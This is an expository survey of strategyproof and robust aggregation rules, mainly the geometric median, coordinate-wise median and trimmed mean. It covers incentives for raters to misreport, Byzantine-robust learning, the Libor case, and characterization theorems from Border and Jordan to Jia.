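The theorem's large ratios involve tiny distances. With V other raters, the proof places the ideal point V^(−3/2) from the honest outcome. For 10,000 raters, that is a millionth of a unit, in an example where the two camps are 2X units apart. A rater who is already that close to their ideal outcome has little reason to misreport. If the ideal point is further away, the rater has more to gain, but the curve of the ellipse then lowers the ratio.

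El-Mhamdi and colleagues similarly think strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice, because a rater's ideal point must be in a very precise place for the gain to be large. They also point out that working out the best lie requires gathering information and risks exposure. Ben, for instance, could not have found his report of (1, 0.15) without a good idea of what Ann and Cai would report. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that covers every possible set of reports, so guarantees for large crowds need assumptions about how the reports are spread.

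El-Mhamdi and colleagues also worry about a vicious cycle. A rater's best lie moves their report towards the line along which the reports already vary most. If many raters lie in this way, the reports vary even less in other directions, which increases the incentive to lie. Raters might eventually ignore every question except the most divisive one. The proof suggests this possibility, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not model the process.

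Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice*, analyse what can happen when all raters are strategic. They consider situations in which no rater can gain by changing their own report and nobody lies more than they need to. They compare the raters' total distance from the resulting outcome with their total distance from the outcome of honest reporting. For the rule that minimizes the sum of straight-line distances, the worst-case ratio of the first total to the second is infinite, even if all reports and outcomes must lie in a box, such as a rating scale with end points.

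Inside a box, no rater can be further from the outcome than the length of the box's longest diagonal. This ratio can therefore grow without limit only when honest reports would have brought the average distance close to zero, meaning that the raters nearly agreed. Bailey and Tovey's result shows that strategic reporting can greatly increase the average distance, relative to honest reporting, in such cases, but it does not establish that the loss is large when raters disagree widely.

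## How large the gain is when there are many raters

The proof that the geometric median has no finite α places every rater at a corner of a thin rectangle. Real raters are rarely arranged this way, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues also study V raters whose reports are drawn independently from one probability distribution. They ask how much one additional rater, who may know all those reports, can gain by lying.

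With many raters, the guarantee is a weaker one, called asymptotic α-strategyproofness. *For any small margin ε and small probability δ, once V is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the other raters' reports, no misreport shrinks the free rater's distance to the outcome by more than a factor of 1 + α + ε, whatever the rater's ideal point.* When the bound holds for a draw of the other reports, it holds for every ideal point and every misreport at once, so it is stricter than a bound on the average gain. How large V must be depends on ε, δ and the distribution of the reports.

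### The menu becomes an ellipsoid

Let g be the geometric median of the other reports, and let H now be the Hessian at g of the *average* distance to those reports instead of the total distance. The free rater's menu, when small, is then approximately the set of points z where

‖H(z − g)‖ ≤ 1/V.

This is an ellipsoid with half-axes 1/(Vλ), one for each eigenvalue λ of H.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes accurate when there are many raters, if the distribution has a smooth density, a finite average distance from the origin and at least five dimensions.

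1. The geometric median of V random reports lies roughly 1/√V from the geometric median of the whole distribution.
2. The report nearest to that point is much farther away, at a distance of roughly V^(−1/d) in d dimensions, because a small ball of radius r catches a share of the reports proportional to r^d.
3. The menu has a width of order 1/V, so it fits easily into this empty region. No report is close enough for its pull to swing round abruptly, and H is nearly constant across the menu.

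The menu is then convex, so it lies on one side of the flat surface that touches it at the honest outcome. No lie can bring the outcome closer to the rater's ideal point than that surface is.

The proof needs five dimensions to control the second and third derivatives, which can be large near a report. The density condition matters more in practice, because whole-number ratings have no density and many raters may report exactly the same point. If the geometric median falls on such a point, a single rater's menu can shrink to that point alone, so that rater cannot gain by misreporting.

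### Skewness

If p is the free rater's pull at the honest outcome, the perpendicular to the menu's edge points along Hp. The largest possible gain therefore depends on how far H can turn a vector. El-Mhamdi and colleagues define the skewness of H as the largest value, over all nonzero vectors p, of

‖p‖·‖Hp‖ / (p·Hp) − 1.

The fraction is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between p and Hp, where H is the Hessian at the geometric median of the distribution. The main theorem is that *the geometric median is asymptotically α-strategyproof with α equal to the skewness of H*.

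Skewness depends on the ratio Λ of the largest eigenvalue of H to the smallest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1, and that the lower bound is exact in two dimensions. It is in fact exact in every dimension, by an inequality due to the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich. Let a and b be the smallest and largest eigenvalues, let p have length 1, and write m for p·Hp. Every eigenvalue λ satisfies (λ − a)(b − λ) ≥ 0, so ‖Hp‖² ≤ (a + b)m − ab. Dividing by m² gives

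‖Hp‖²/m² ≤ (a + b)/m − ab/m².

The right-hand side is largest at m = 2ab/(a + b), where it equals (a + b)²/(4ab). The square root of this maximum is (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ), which is much smaller than the upper bound Λ when the eigenvalues differ a lot.

| Eigenvalue ratio Λ | Largest gain factor | Largest cut in the rater's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1.06 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 9 | 1.67 | 40% |
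| 100 | 5.05 | 80% |

### Which crowds have a large ratio

El-Mhamdi and colleagues interpret the directions in which reports vary most as the polarised ones, and conclude that flatter distributions give weaker guarantees. But flatness alone has little effect. Suppose reports in the plane follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with a standard deviation k times as large for caution as for detail. Averaging the curvature over this distribution gives Λ = 1.41 for k = 2, 2.74 for k = 10 and 4.08 for k = 40, and the largest gain factors are 1.01, 1.13 and 1.26 respectively. For large k, Λ is close to ln(4k) − 1, so Λ = 100 would require k to exceed 10⁴³.

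The rectangle does far worse because its middle is empty. With corners at (±10, ±1), Λ is 100 and the factor is 5.05. Replacing 1 percent of those raters with moderates, whose reports have a Gaussian distribution around the centre with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, lowers the factor to about 2.0. Replacing 5 percent lowers it to about 1.24. When the outcome is close to a report, a small sideways move greatly changes the direction of that report's pull, so even a few moderates near the centre resist movement in every direction. Two camps with almost nobody between them therefore raise the factor much more than wide disagreement alone does.

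A designer can estimate Λ from the reports. For each report, the designer finds the distance r to the geometric median and the unit vector u pointing from the report to the median, then computes the matrix (I − uuᵀ)/r, where I is the identity matrix. The average of these matrices estimates H. If raters have already misreported, the estimate reflects the incentives that their reports create, which may differ from those under honest reporting.

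El-Mhamdi and colleagues also ran a simulation in two dimensions, which their theorem does not cover. They drew 500,000 reports from a Gaussian distribution with variances c and 1/c, so that c is the ratio of the two standard deviations. They then added a bloc of 5,000 strategic raters who shared one ideal point and held about 1 percent of the voting power. Each coordinate of the ideal point was the most extreme value the bloc could make the outcome reach along that axis. They searched a grid around that point for the best misreport for the whole bloc to submit.

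The gain rose with c, but α stayed below 0.2 on a plot that runs to c = 40. The ellipse approximation fits this well, giving an α of about 0.18 at c = 40 for an ideal point chosen in this way, compared with 0.26 for the worst possible one. The experiment supports the theory but doesn't measure the worst case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues caution that an effective lie may exist even when a search finds none.

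### A large factor can mean a tiny distance

As the number of raters grows, the gain factor does not shrink, but the distance a rater can gain by lying does. The honest outcome and the outcome of the best lie are both on the menu, so by the triangle inequality, lying cannot bring the outcome closer to the rater's preferred point by more than the menu's greatest width. With V raters, that width is about 2/(Vλ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue.

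Suppose there are 1,000 other raters whose reports have standard deviation 10 for caution and 1 for detail. The menu is then an ellipse about 0.025 wide and 0.009 tall. If a rater's ideal point is at distance D from the honest outcome and the menu has width w, with D larger than w, the gain factor is at most D/(D − w). At a distance of 1, that is less than 1.03. To come near the limit of 1.13 for this distribution, the rater's ideal point must be within about 0.22 of the honest outcome. With 10,000 raters, that distance and the menu's dimensions are ten times smaller. The effort needed to find the right lie does not fall in the same way as the number of raters grows, so the geometric median is safer against isolated raters than its worst-case theorem suggests.

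A bloc with a shared ideal point weakens this protection. If k raters send the same report, they act like a single rater with a pull of strength k, and the half-axes of their menu are about k/(Vλ). The ellipse keeps its shape while the bloc is a small share of the crowd, so the largest gain factor stays about the same. But the ellipse's size depends on the bloc's share, not the crowd's size. In the example above, a bloc equal to 1 percent of the other raters has a menu about 0.25 wide and 0.09 tall, whether it has 10 raters among 1,000 or 10,000 among a million. Recruiting more honest raters shrinks the menu only if the bloc does not grow in proportion.

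### Raters who care more about some dimensions

So far, each rater has cared equally about a unit of movement in any direction. El-Mhamdi and colleagues drop this assumption by letting a rater minimise ‖S(x − t)‖, where x is the outcome, t is the ideal point and S is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. If S is diagonal, its entries are the weights the rater puts on each coordinate. The bound α then becomes the skewness of S⁻¹HS⁻¹, and the gain is measured in the rater's weighted distance.

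Suppose H is diagonal with entries 1 for caution and 9 for detail, so the outcome moves more easily on caution.

| Weights on caution and detail | Diagonal of S⁻¹HS⁻¹ | Largest gain factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 9 | 1.67 |
| 3 and 1 | 1/9 and 9 | 4.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The incentive to lie is strongest for a rater who cares mostly about the polarised question, which is awkward because people often care about the questions that divide them. A rater who cares mostly about the question on which others agree may have no incentive to lie.

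The last row also shows that the theorem's statement has a misprint. It gives H = S^(1/2) as a case in which the skewness is zero, but the exponent should be 2. The skewness is zero when S⁻¹HS⁻¹ is a multiple of the identity, which happens exactly when H is a multiple of S², as in the table, where S² has entries 1 and 9. With H = S^(1/2), the matrix would be S^(−3/2), which is skewed unless the rater weights all directions equally. The paper's appendix derives the correct exponent, and its numerical example uses it.

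### Stretching the space first

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a remedy called the skewed geometric median. The designer multiplies every report by a matrix Σ, takes the geometric median and multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹. This gives the point z that minimises the sum of the distances ‖Σ(z − xᵢ)‖. The bound keeps the same form, with H replaced by the Hessian of the new average distance at the new median.

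They describe the method as weakening pulls along polarised dimensions, but their formulas imply the opposite for raters who weight all directions equally. They identify Σ = H^(−1/2) as a matrix that works under special conditions, and it stretches the directions in which H is small, which are the polarised ones. A rater's maximum pull along a coordinate is proportional to that coordinate's stretch, so this choice makes pulls along polarised dimensions relatively stronger.

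The Gaussian crowd with k = 10 confirms this. Setting Σ = H^(−1/2) shrinks detail to about 0.60 of its size relative to caution and reduces the largest gain factor from 1.13 to about 1.003. A small gain remains because stretching the reports also changes the curvature that the stretching was meant to correct. Shrinking detail to about 0.55 instead removes the gain in the limit of a large crowd.

Stretching in the opposite direction does harm, and a designer could easily do it by accident, because dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before aggregating is a common way to put different questions on the same scale. In this crowd, doing so raises the largest gain factor from 1.13 to 5.05 for raters who weight a unit of caution and a unit of detail equally. It removes the gain only for raters whose dissatisfaction also grows in proportion to distance measured in standard deviations.

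No choice of Σ helps with the two camps in the rectangle, although choosing Σ works for the bell-shaped crowd, where it was hardly needed. Whatever Σ is, the distance ‖Σ(z − x)‖ changes at a constant rate as z moves straight towards or away from x. In the plane, all its curvature is therefore at right angles to z − x, and Σ can change only how much curvature each report contributes. Every corner (±X, ±1) contributes curvature along the two axes in the ratio 1 to X². Any weighted sum of these contributions has the same ratio, so Λ cannot fall below X².

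El-Mhamdi and colleagues left open whether a suitable matrix exists for smooth distributions in general, whether it is unique up to scale, and how to compute it. They proved that if two raters have weight matrices that are not multiples of each other, no skewed geometric median is asymptotically strategyproof for both. How best to compromise among raters with different priorities is also an open problem. Jia (2026) studies exact rather than asymptotic strategyproofness.

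### Raters who supply data instead of vectors

Raters often answer questions instead of stating a vector, and an algorithm infers their preferences from the answers. *Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called Licchavi for this setting. It fits a personal model θᵢ to each rater's answers and, at the same time, a shared model ρ. It minimises a loss that combines how badly each personal model fits that rater's answers with a penalty for the gap between each θᵢ and ρ. For a gap of size z in one coordinate, the penalty is proportional to √(δ² + z²), where δ is a small number that shrinks as the rater supplies more answers.

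This penalty is a smoothed absolute value, so no rater can pull any coordinate of the shared model with more than a fixed force. Raters with few answers also pull more weakly when the gap is small. Licchavi is therefore closer to a coordinate-wise median than to a geometric median.

Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a rater can manipulate the result no more with false answers than with a false vector, under a condition which ensures that enough honest answers reveal a rater's model. Under that condition, Licchavi closely recovers the model of any rater who gives enough honest answers, whatever data the others submit. Conversely, a rater can imitate any false vector by answering many questions as if that vector were true.

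The positive theorem also requires the measure of fit to split into separate terms for each coordinate. The free rater's menu is then an interval in each coordinate, so the clamp argument for the median on a line applies. With high probability, honest answers are optimal up to a small error once the rater has answered enough questions. Without this condition, Licchavi is not α-strategyproof for any finite α. An answer that depends on caution and detail together links the two coordinates, so a rater may gain on one by misreporting the other.

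For large crowds, Farhadkhani and colleagues approximate the other raters' influence with a quadratic function and bound the gain by a quantity they call crookedness, which is never larger than skewness and is sometimes smaller. If the axes of the ellipsoid line up with the coordinates, a rater cannot gain at all, however flat the ellipsoid is. They argue that the approximation is good when the crowd is large, but leave the proof to future work.

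Another test of Licchavi fine-tuned a small language model to predict the next word in posts by 100 Twitter users during the 2016 US presidential election. The shared model improved about as much as it did under a standard method with a squared penalty, a type that a single strategic user can manipulate arbitrarily. The test measured prediction accuracy and did not include users who lied.

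## Why limits on outliers do not stop strategic raters

A stronger form of robustness does not necessarily prevent misreporting. Research on Byzantine learning has produced many robust rules and a precise measure of how well they withstand bad reports. But the measure takes the remaining reports as given, and under most of these rules a rater can gain by misreporting in a way that no outlier test would flag.

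### What a robust rule guarantees

The breakdown point shows only whether the damage from bad reports is finite. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measures how large that damage can be in distributed training, where many machines each propose a change to a shared model and a server combines the proposals. F is the rule for combining reports, and f is the number of bad reports among n.

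*A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every list of n reports and every set S of n − f of them,*

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S),

*where x̄ is the mean of the reports in S.*

The inequality has to hold for every S because the designer does not know which reports are honest. The honest spread is the square root of the average on the right, which for single numbers is the standard deviation. The distance between the outcome and the honest mean is then at most √κ times the honest spread.

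Allouah and colleagues prove a lower limit on κ with reports of 0 and 1.

1. Suppose n − f raters report 0 and f raters report 1.
2. The raters at 1 may be the bad ones. The honest raters then agree exactly and their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0.
3. The bad raters may instead be f of those at 0. The honest reports are then n − 2f zeros and f ones, with mean f/(n − f) and mean squared spread f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².
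4. The list of reports is the same in both cases, so the rule still returns 0. Its squared error is now (f/(n − f))². Dividing by the mean squared spread gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

With two bad raters out of ten, κ is at least 1/3, so no rule can guarantee an error below 0.58 times the spread of the honest reports. The same example shows why these guarantees assume an honest majority. If five of the ten raters may be bad and the reports are five zeros and five ones, the rule would have to return both 0 and 1, because either group could be the honest one.

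Allouah and colleagues prove an upper limit on D, the distance between the geometric median and the honest mean. Let T be the honest reports' total distance from the honest mean. Moving from the honest mean to the geometric median increases the total distance to the honest reports by at least (n − f)D − 2T and reduces the total distance to the bad reports by at most fD. The geometric median minimises the total distance to all reports, so the move cannot increase that total, which gives (n − 2f)D ≤ 2T. Hence D is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the honest spread.

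Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ that works. They list its exact value as an open problem for the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. Cantelli's inequality gives the answer for the coordinate-wise median. In any list of numbers, at most a share 1/(1 + t²) can be t or more standard deviations below the mean. With ten raters, at least five reports are at or below the lower middle one, and at least 5 − f of these are honest. The outcome can therefore be at most √(5/(5 − f)) standard deviations of the honest reports below their mean. The limit above the mean is tighter, and the bound is exact when the honest reports are 5 − f zeros and five ones and the bad reports are all 0. Summing the squared errors over coordinates extends the result to vectors.

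The table gives the largest error for ten raters, measured in honest spreads. The trimmed mean drops the f lowest and f highest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

| Bad reports | Lower limit for any rule | Coordinate-wise median, exact | Trimmed mean, proved ceiling | Geometric median, proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 1.63 | 2.67 |
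| 3 | 0.87 | 1.58 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

These errors are small when honest raters nearly agree, as they might on a question of fact, but honest raters may disagree more on questions of value. Suppose they split evenly between −8 and 8 on a scale from −10 to 10, giving a spread of 8. With two bad reports among ten, even a rule with the lowest possible κ would be allowed an error of up to 4.6 points. Allouah and colleagues note that such differences can hide bad reports, since a server can mistake an honest machine with unusual data for a faulty one.

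The median is especially vulnerable when honest raters split evenly between two values. If 50 honest raters report −1 and 50 report 1, a single bad report of 1 makes the median 1, which is one standard deviation from the honest mean of 0. Adding more honest raters in the same proportions leaves the median at 1. A trimmed mean that drops one report at each end returns about 0.01.

The designer also has to guess f. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) shows that guessing too low and guessing too high both do harm. If the guess is too low, the guarantee can fail completely, as when a trimmed mean drops one report at each end and two raters report a million. If it is too high, accuracy suffers. A rule for ten raters that tolerates four bad reports must return 0 when six raters report 0 and four report 1. If all ten are honest,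 the error is 0.82 spreads. Strategic raters make the guess harder, because if the designer expects everyone to shade their report, no value of f below n/2 is large enough.

### Lies inside the accepted range

Suppose five raters have ideal points 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and the rule drops the lowest and highest reports and averages the other three. Honest reports give 5. If the rater at 6 reports 9 instead, the rule still drops 0 and 10 because 9 is below 10, and the average of 4, 5 and 9 is 6, which is that rater's ideal point. The median is 5 in both cases.

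The trimmed mean fails because it averages after it clamps. Sort the other raters' reports as y₁ ≤ … ≤ yₙ₋₁, and suppose the rule drops k reports at each end. When the remaining rater reports x, the outcome is

(clamp of x to [yₖ, yₙ₋ₖ] + yₖ₊₁ + … + yₙ₋ₖ₋₁) / (n − 2k).

In the example, the outcome is (clamp of x to [0, 10] + 9)/3, where x is one rater's report. The clamp makes the rule robust because it limits the outcomes the rater can reach to a bounded interval, here from 3 to 6.33. Because of the division by 3, the outcome moves only a third as far as the report, so an honest rater gets less of what they want than they could by exaggerating. The division disappears only when the rule keeps a single report, which makes it the median.

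A rater can also gain by exaggerating under other robust rules. If the designer clips every report to the range from 0 to 10 and averages all five, the rater at 6 can report 10 and raise the outcome from 5 to 5.8. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that use distances between reports. Minimum-diameter averaging finds the most tightly packed group of a given size and averages it. With groups of three, honest reports give 5, the average of 4, 5 and 6. If the rater at 6 reports 8.9, the tightest group is 4, 5 and 8.9, and the outcome is 5.97. Multi-Krum scores each report by its total distance to its nearest neighbours and averages the reports with the lowest scores. Under either filter, as long as the same reports are accepted, each one affects the outcome as it would in an ordinary mean of those reports.

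A procedure that improves robustness can even stop the median from being strategyproof. Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports closest to it, including itself, and then applies another robust rule. They prove that the new κ is at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1), a bound that shrinks as the share of bad reports falls. The same five raters, with f = 2, provide an example.

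| | Reports | After mixing | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 3, 5, 5, 5, 7 | 5 |
| The rater at 6 reports 9 | 0, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 3, 3, 6, 8, 8 | 6 |

The conflict arises partly because κ measures error against the honest *mean*. Rules that average many reports therefore tend to do well on it, but averaging rewards exaggeration. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, and their upper bound on its coefficient falls once the rule averages enough reports. The median, which does not average reports, can be a full spread from the honest mean in a large, evenly split crowd, even without any bad reports.

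Raters don't have to be hostile to distort the result. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, consider organisations that train one model together and care only about its accuracy on their own data. In one example, four organisations want different values for a single parameter, and honest updates lead to 1.25. The first organisation wants 0, and by tripling its updates it moves the result to 0.94. This cuts its own loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third organisation's loss from 3.69 to 5.39. In a related model where everyone may rescale their reports, they find that with many participants the equilibrium leaves all of them with larger errors than honesty would.

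### A trimmed mean with money at stake

Libor, a benchmark interest rate, was for years a trimmed mean of the rates that a panel of banks reported each day, with the top and bottom quarter of reports dropped. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, explain that a single bank could still move the rate, contrary to a common belief. They take the seven reports for the Australian dollar on 29 June 2012 and suppose that the lowest bank had matched the highest. The rule would have discarded that bank's report either way, but the second-lowest report, 3.99 percent, would have dropped out of the average, and the previously excluded 4.03 percent would have entered it. The rate would have risen by 0.8 basis points (0.008 percentage points).

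Eisl and colleagues repeated such calculations on reports from 2005 to 2012. One bank could have moved the rate by 1.13 basis points on average in the Australian dollar panel, which had seven banks at the end of the period, and by 0.45 in the US dollar panel, which had 18. Three banks together could have moved these rates by 3.47 and 1.50 basis points. Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that a change of one basis point could gain or lose it 68 million euros.

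These figures measure what banks could have done, but there is also evidence that banks did manipulate their reports. *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017) reports fines of more than 9 billion dollars. It also cites work by Snider and Youle, whose model predicts that manipulated reports will bunch around the cutoffs, as they do in the Libor data. A bank would stop there because the clamp prevents a more extreme report from having any further effect, and such a report only attracts attention. Bunching alone does not prove that a particular bank manipulated its reports. Eisl and colleagues think it virtually impossible to prove manipulation from the reports, because banks' credit quality and need for cash also affect what they report. Investigators relied on emails and telephone calls.

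Replacing the trimmed mean with the median would have cut the possible effect of misreporting by about a third, but it would not have made the banks truthful. The median gives raters no reason to lie when they are asked which outcome they want. For Libor, each bank was asked for its borrowing cost, while the outcome it wanted depended on its trades, so the median would have given it no reason to answer honestly.

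### Lies more typical than the truth

The best lie against a trimmed mean is usually more extreme than the truth, though still within bounds, whereas the best lie against the geometric median can be less extreme. Under the geometric median, a rater can obtain any point on their menu by reporting that point, so they need not report anything more extreme than the best outcome available to them. For example, Hana, whose ideal point is (0, 4), can get the outcome (1.73, 3) by reporting it, and that report is closer to both of the other raters than her ideal point is.

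When there are many raters, the menu is a tiny region around the geometric median of the others' reports, so a rater can place their best lie almost at the centre of the reports. A filter that removed the reports farthest from the centre would remove many honest reports before it removed this lie. In the thin-rectangle example, the best lie also looks more typical than the truth.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues fear a vicious cycle in which such lies flatten the crowd and so encourage more of them, but their argument is informal, not a theorem. The Gaussian crowds considered earlier suggest that the cycle may be slow when there are many moderates. If raters' reports varied ten times as much on caution as on detail, and all raters shrank their differences on detail to a quarter of their size, the ratio would rise from 10 to 40, but the largest gain factor would rise only from 1.13 to 1.26. With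 two camps and nobody in the middle, the same flattening would raise the largest factor from about 5 to about 20. The argument is therefore most worrying for crowds that are already the most divided.

### What robustness still limits

A cap on the damage a minority can do applies whether its raters are strategic or faulty. Under the trimmed mean, the rater at 6 gained one unit by lying, but even a rater who wanted 1,000 could not have raised the outcome above 6.33. The geometric median's limit on colluding minorities also holds when they are strategic. This may be enough protection for a designer who mainly fears a small organised campaign.

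The cap is tight only when the honest reports are close together. Chakarov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small fraction of malicious participants damaged a jointly trained model with updates that looked benign. If most raters are strategic, the inequality still holds, but it then compares the outcome with a mean of exaggerated reports, which may be far from what the raters want.

Strategyproofness does not limit the damage a malicious rater can do. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026), which studies how a planner can learn the preferences of people in a network, warns that its strategyproof mechanisms may not withstand agents who misreport out of malice, against their own interest. It proposes that some agents audit others' reports, but an auditor who does not know the preferences of everyone else in the network can estimate another agent's preference only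 with great uncertainty.

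## Which robust rules are strategyproof in several dimensions

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median both limit the damage a minority can do, but only the coordinate-wise median also prevents raters from gaining by misreporting. It does so because every rater's menu is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Suppose four raters have reported (2, 1), (5, 7), (6, 3) and (9, 4) for caution and detail. A fifth rater can put the median for caution anywhere in [5, 6] and the median for detail anywhere in [3, 4]. The two choices are independent, so the menu is the whole rectangle. If the fifth rater reports (8, 3.5), the rule clamps each number to its interval and returns (6, 3.5).

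*Clamping each coordinate gives the point of the box nearest to the report.* The squared straight-line distance from an ideal point t to an outcome z is

(z₁ − t₁)² + … + (z_d − t_d)².

On a box, each coordinate of z can vary independently, so the sum is smallest when each term is as small as possible. The clamps minimize each term. An honest report therefore always yields the nearest menu point, so the rule is strategyproof in any number of dimensions.

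Under the geometric median, Ben's lens-shaped menu let him trade a little detail for more caution. Under the coordinate-wise median, with Ann at (0, 0) and Cai at (0, 1), his menu is the segment between their reports. His honest report of (1, 0) gives him (0, 0), the point on that segment nearest to his report. His earlier lie, (1, 0.15), would give him (0, 0.15), which is farther from (1, 0).

The rule is also robust. As on a line, a strict minority cannot move the median of any coordinate outside the range of the honest reports, so the outcome stays inside the smallest axis-parallel box that contains every honest report.

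### Raters who weigh the coordinates differently

Clamping also gives raters no reason to lie when they care more about one coordinate than another. If a squared deviation on caution counts nine times as much as one on detail, each term of the sum is still smallest at the clamped value, so the best point of the box is the same. Under the geometric median, however, unequal weights can increase what a rater gains by lying.

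Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, asked which rules are strategyproof for all raters of this kind. They call a preference separable if the rater's ranking of the values for one coordinate never depends on the values of the others. They also assume that outcomes get worse along every straight line leading away from the ideal point. A rule is unanimous if it returns y whenever all raters report y. Their theorem is that *a unanimous rule is strategyproof for all such preferences exactly when it applies a separate one-dimensional rule to each coordinate, and each of these rules is unanimous and strategyproof.*

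Suppose a rater could move the outcome on caution by changing their report on detail. A rater who cares about almost nothing except caution would then choose the detail report with the best effect on caution, whatever level of detail they prefer. The rule would not be strategyproof, so the coordinates must separate. The theorem does not assume anonymity, so it allows a rule under which one rater decides caution and another decides detail. If the rule is anonymous, the outcome on each coordinate is one of Moulin's phantom medians.

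Border and Jordan also proved that a unanimous, strategyproof rule on a line cannot be differentiable everywhere unless it always returns the ideal point of one fixed rater. A clamp has a kink where its output stops changing with the report, and a smooth rule cannot have such a kink. A designer who replaces the absolute values in the median's objective with smooth approximations, as in Licchavi, therefore loses exact strategyproofness.

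*Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, 1993) reached a similar result from a different definition of single-peaked preferences in several dimensions. Under this definition, for any outcome z, a rater prefers every other point in the box between the rater's ideal point and z to z. The paper proved that if a strategyproof rule can return every outcome, it is a generalized median voter scheme. Such a scheme works coordinate by coordinate, like a phantom median, but may give some raters more power than others.

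### Straight-line distance in the plane

These theorems do not settle which rules are strategyproof when all raters care only about straight-line distance. *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d* (Gravin and Jia, 2025) points out that the results for separable quadratic preferences do not carry over directly, because those preferences let raters weigh the coordinates differently. A rule has to be strategyproof for every preference in the family, so more rules may qualify when the family is smaller.

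More rules are strategyproof if raters care only about straight-line distance. One such rule turns the axes by 45 degrees, so that one measures the sum of caution and detail and the other their difference, and takes the median along each. It is strategyproof because turning the axes does not change any straight-line distance. For the reports of Ann, Ben and Cai it returns (0.5, 0.5), whereas the medians along the original axes give (0, 0). Border and Jordan's theorem excludes this rule because a rater who gives caution three times the weight of detail can sometimes gain by misreporting.

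As Jia explains, separable preferences come with a set of axes, while straight-line distance favours no direction. If a strategyproof rule works coordinate by coordinate under straight-line distance, the rule itself must supply the axes. Goel and Hann-Caruthers present three theorems showing that this happens in the plane for an odd number n of raters. In each theorem, the rule takes a median along each of two perpendicular axes, and the assumptions determine how many phantoms it may add.

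| Assumption besides anonymity and strategyproofness | Phantoms on each axis | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | n + 1 | Kim and Roush, 1984 |
| Unanimous | n − 1 | Peters, van der Stel and Storcken, 1993 |
| Pareto efficient | none | Peters, van der Stel and Storcken, 1992 |

The second theorem builds on the first. Peters and colleagues proved that a strategyproof rule in the plane is continuous exactly when its set of possible outcomes is convex. A unanimous rule can return every point of the plane, and the plane is convex, so the rule is continuous and Kim and Roush's theorem applies. Unanimity then forces one phantom on each axis to minus infinity and another to plus infinity. These two cancel, leaving n − 1 phantoms on each axis.

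The coordinate-wise median is the only rule that satisfies the third theorem's conditions, up to the choice of axes, but this result does not extend beyond two dimensions. In *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions*, Kim and Roush also showed that efficiency is impossible in three or more dimensions.

### Jia's theorem for every finite dimension

In September 2026 Jia proved a characterization that covers any finite number of dimensions:

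*Suppose that at least three raters care only about straight-line distance. A rule is anonymous, unanimous, translation-equivariant and strategyproof, and has bounded individual influence, exactly when it has one fixed set of perpendicular axes and one fixed rank between 2 and n − 1 for each axis, and returns the report of that rank on each axis.*

The report of rank k on an axis is the k-th smallest of the raters' values on that axis, also called the k-th order statistic. Ranks from 2 to n − 1 are called interior because they exclude the lowest and highest reports. With three raters, the only interior rank is 2, so the rule must be a coordinate-wise median. The table defines each condition and gives a rule that violates only that condition.

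| Condition | Meaning | A rule that lacks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Swapping two raters' reports never changes the outcome | The coordinate-wise median of four raters, with one rater's report counted twice |
| Translation-equivariant | Adding v to every report adds v to the outcome | On a line, the median of five reports and two phantoms at 0 |
| Bounded individual influence | With the other reports fixed, one rater can reach only a bounded set of outcomes | The lowest report on each axis |
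| Strategyproof | No rater can gain by misreporting | The geometric median of five raters |
| Unanimous | If all raters report y, the outcome is y | None |

The first three examples are Jia's. In the second, the rule returns 2 for the reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Subtracting 3 from each report changes the result to 0, whereas a translation-equivariant rule would return −1.

Translation equivariance and strategyproofness together imply unanimity, so no rule can fail unanimity alone. A translation-equivariant rule can return any point y, because shifting all the reports by the same vector shifts the outcome by that vector. Suppose some list of reports produces y, and we replace the reports with y one at a time. At each step the rater could get y by keeping the old report, so a strategyproof rule must also return y when the rater reports y. The outcome is therefore still y when every report is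 y.

A designer is most likely to give up translation equivariance. This condition makes sense when no outcome is special in advance. On a rating scale with a meaningful zero, or when changing nothing is a natural default, a designer may prefer phantoms that hold the outcome near that zero or default. Such rules can also be strategyproof and robust, like the median with two phantoms at 0. Jia leaves open how to characterize strategyproof rules without translation equivariance or without bounded individual influence.

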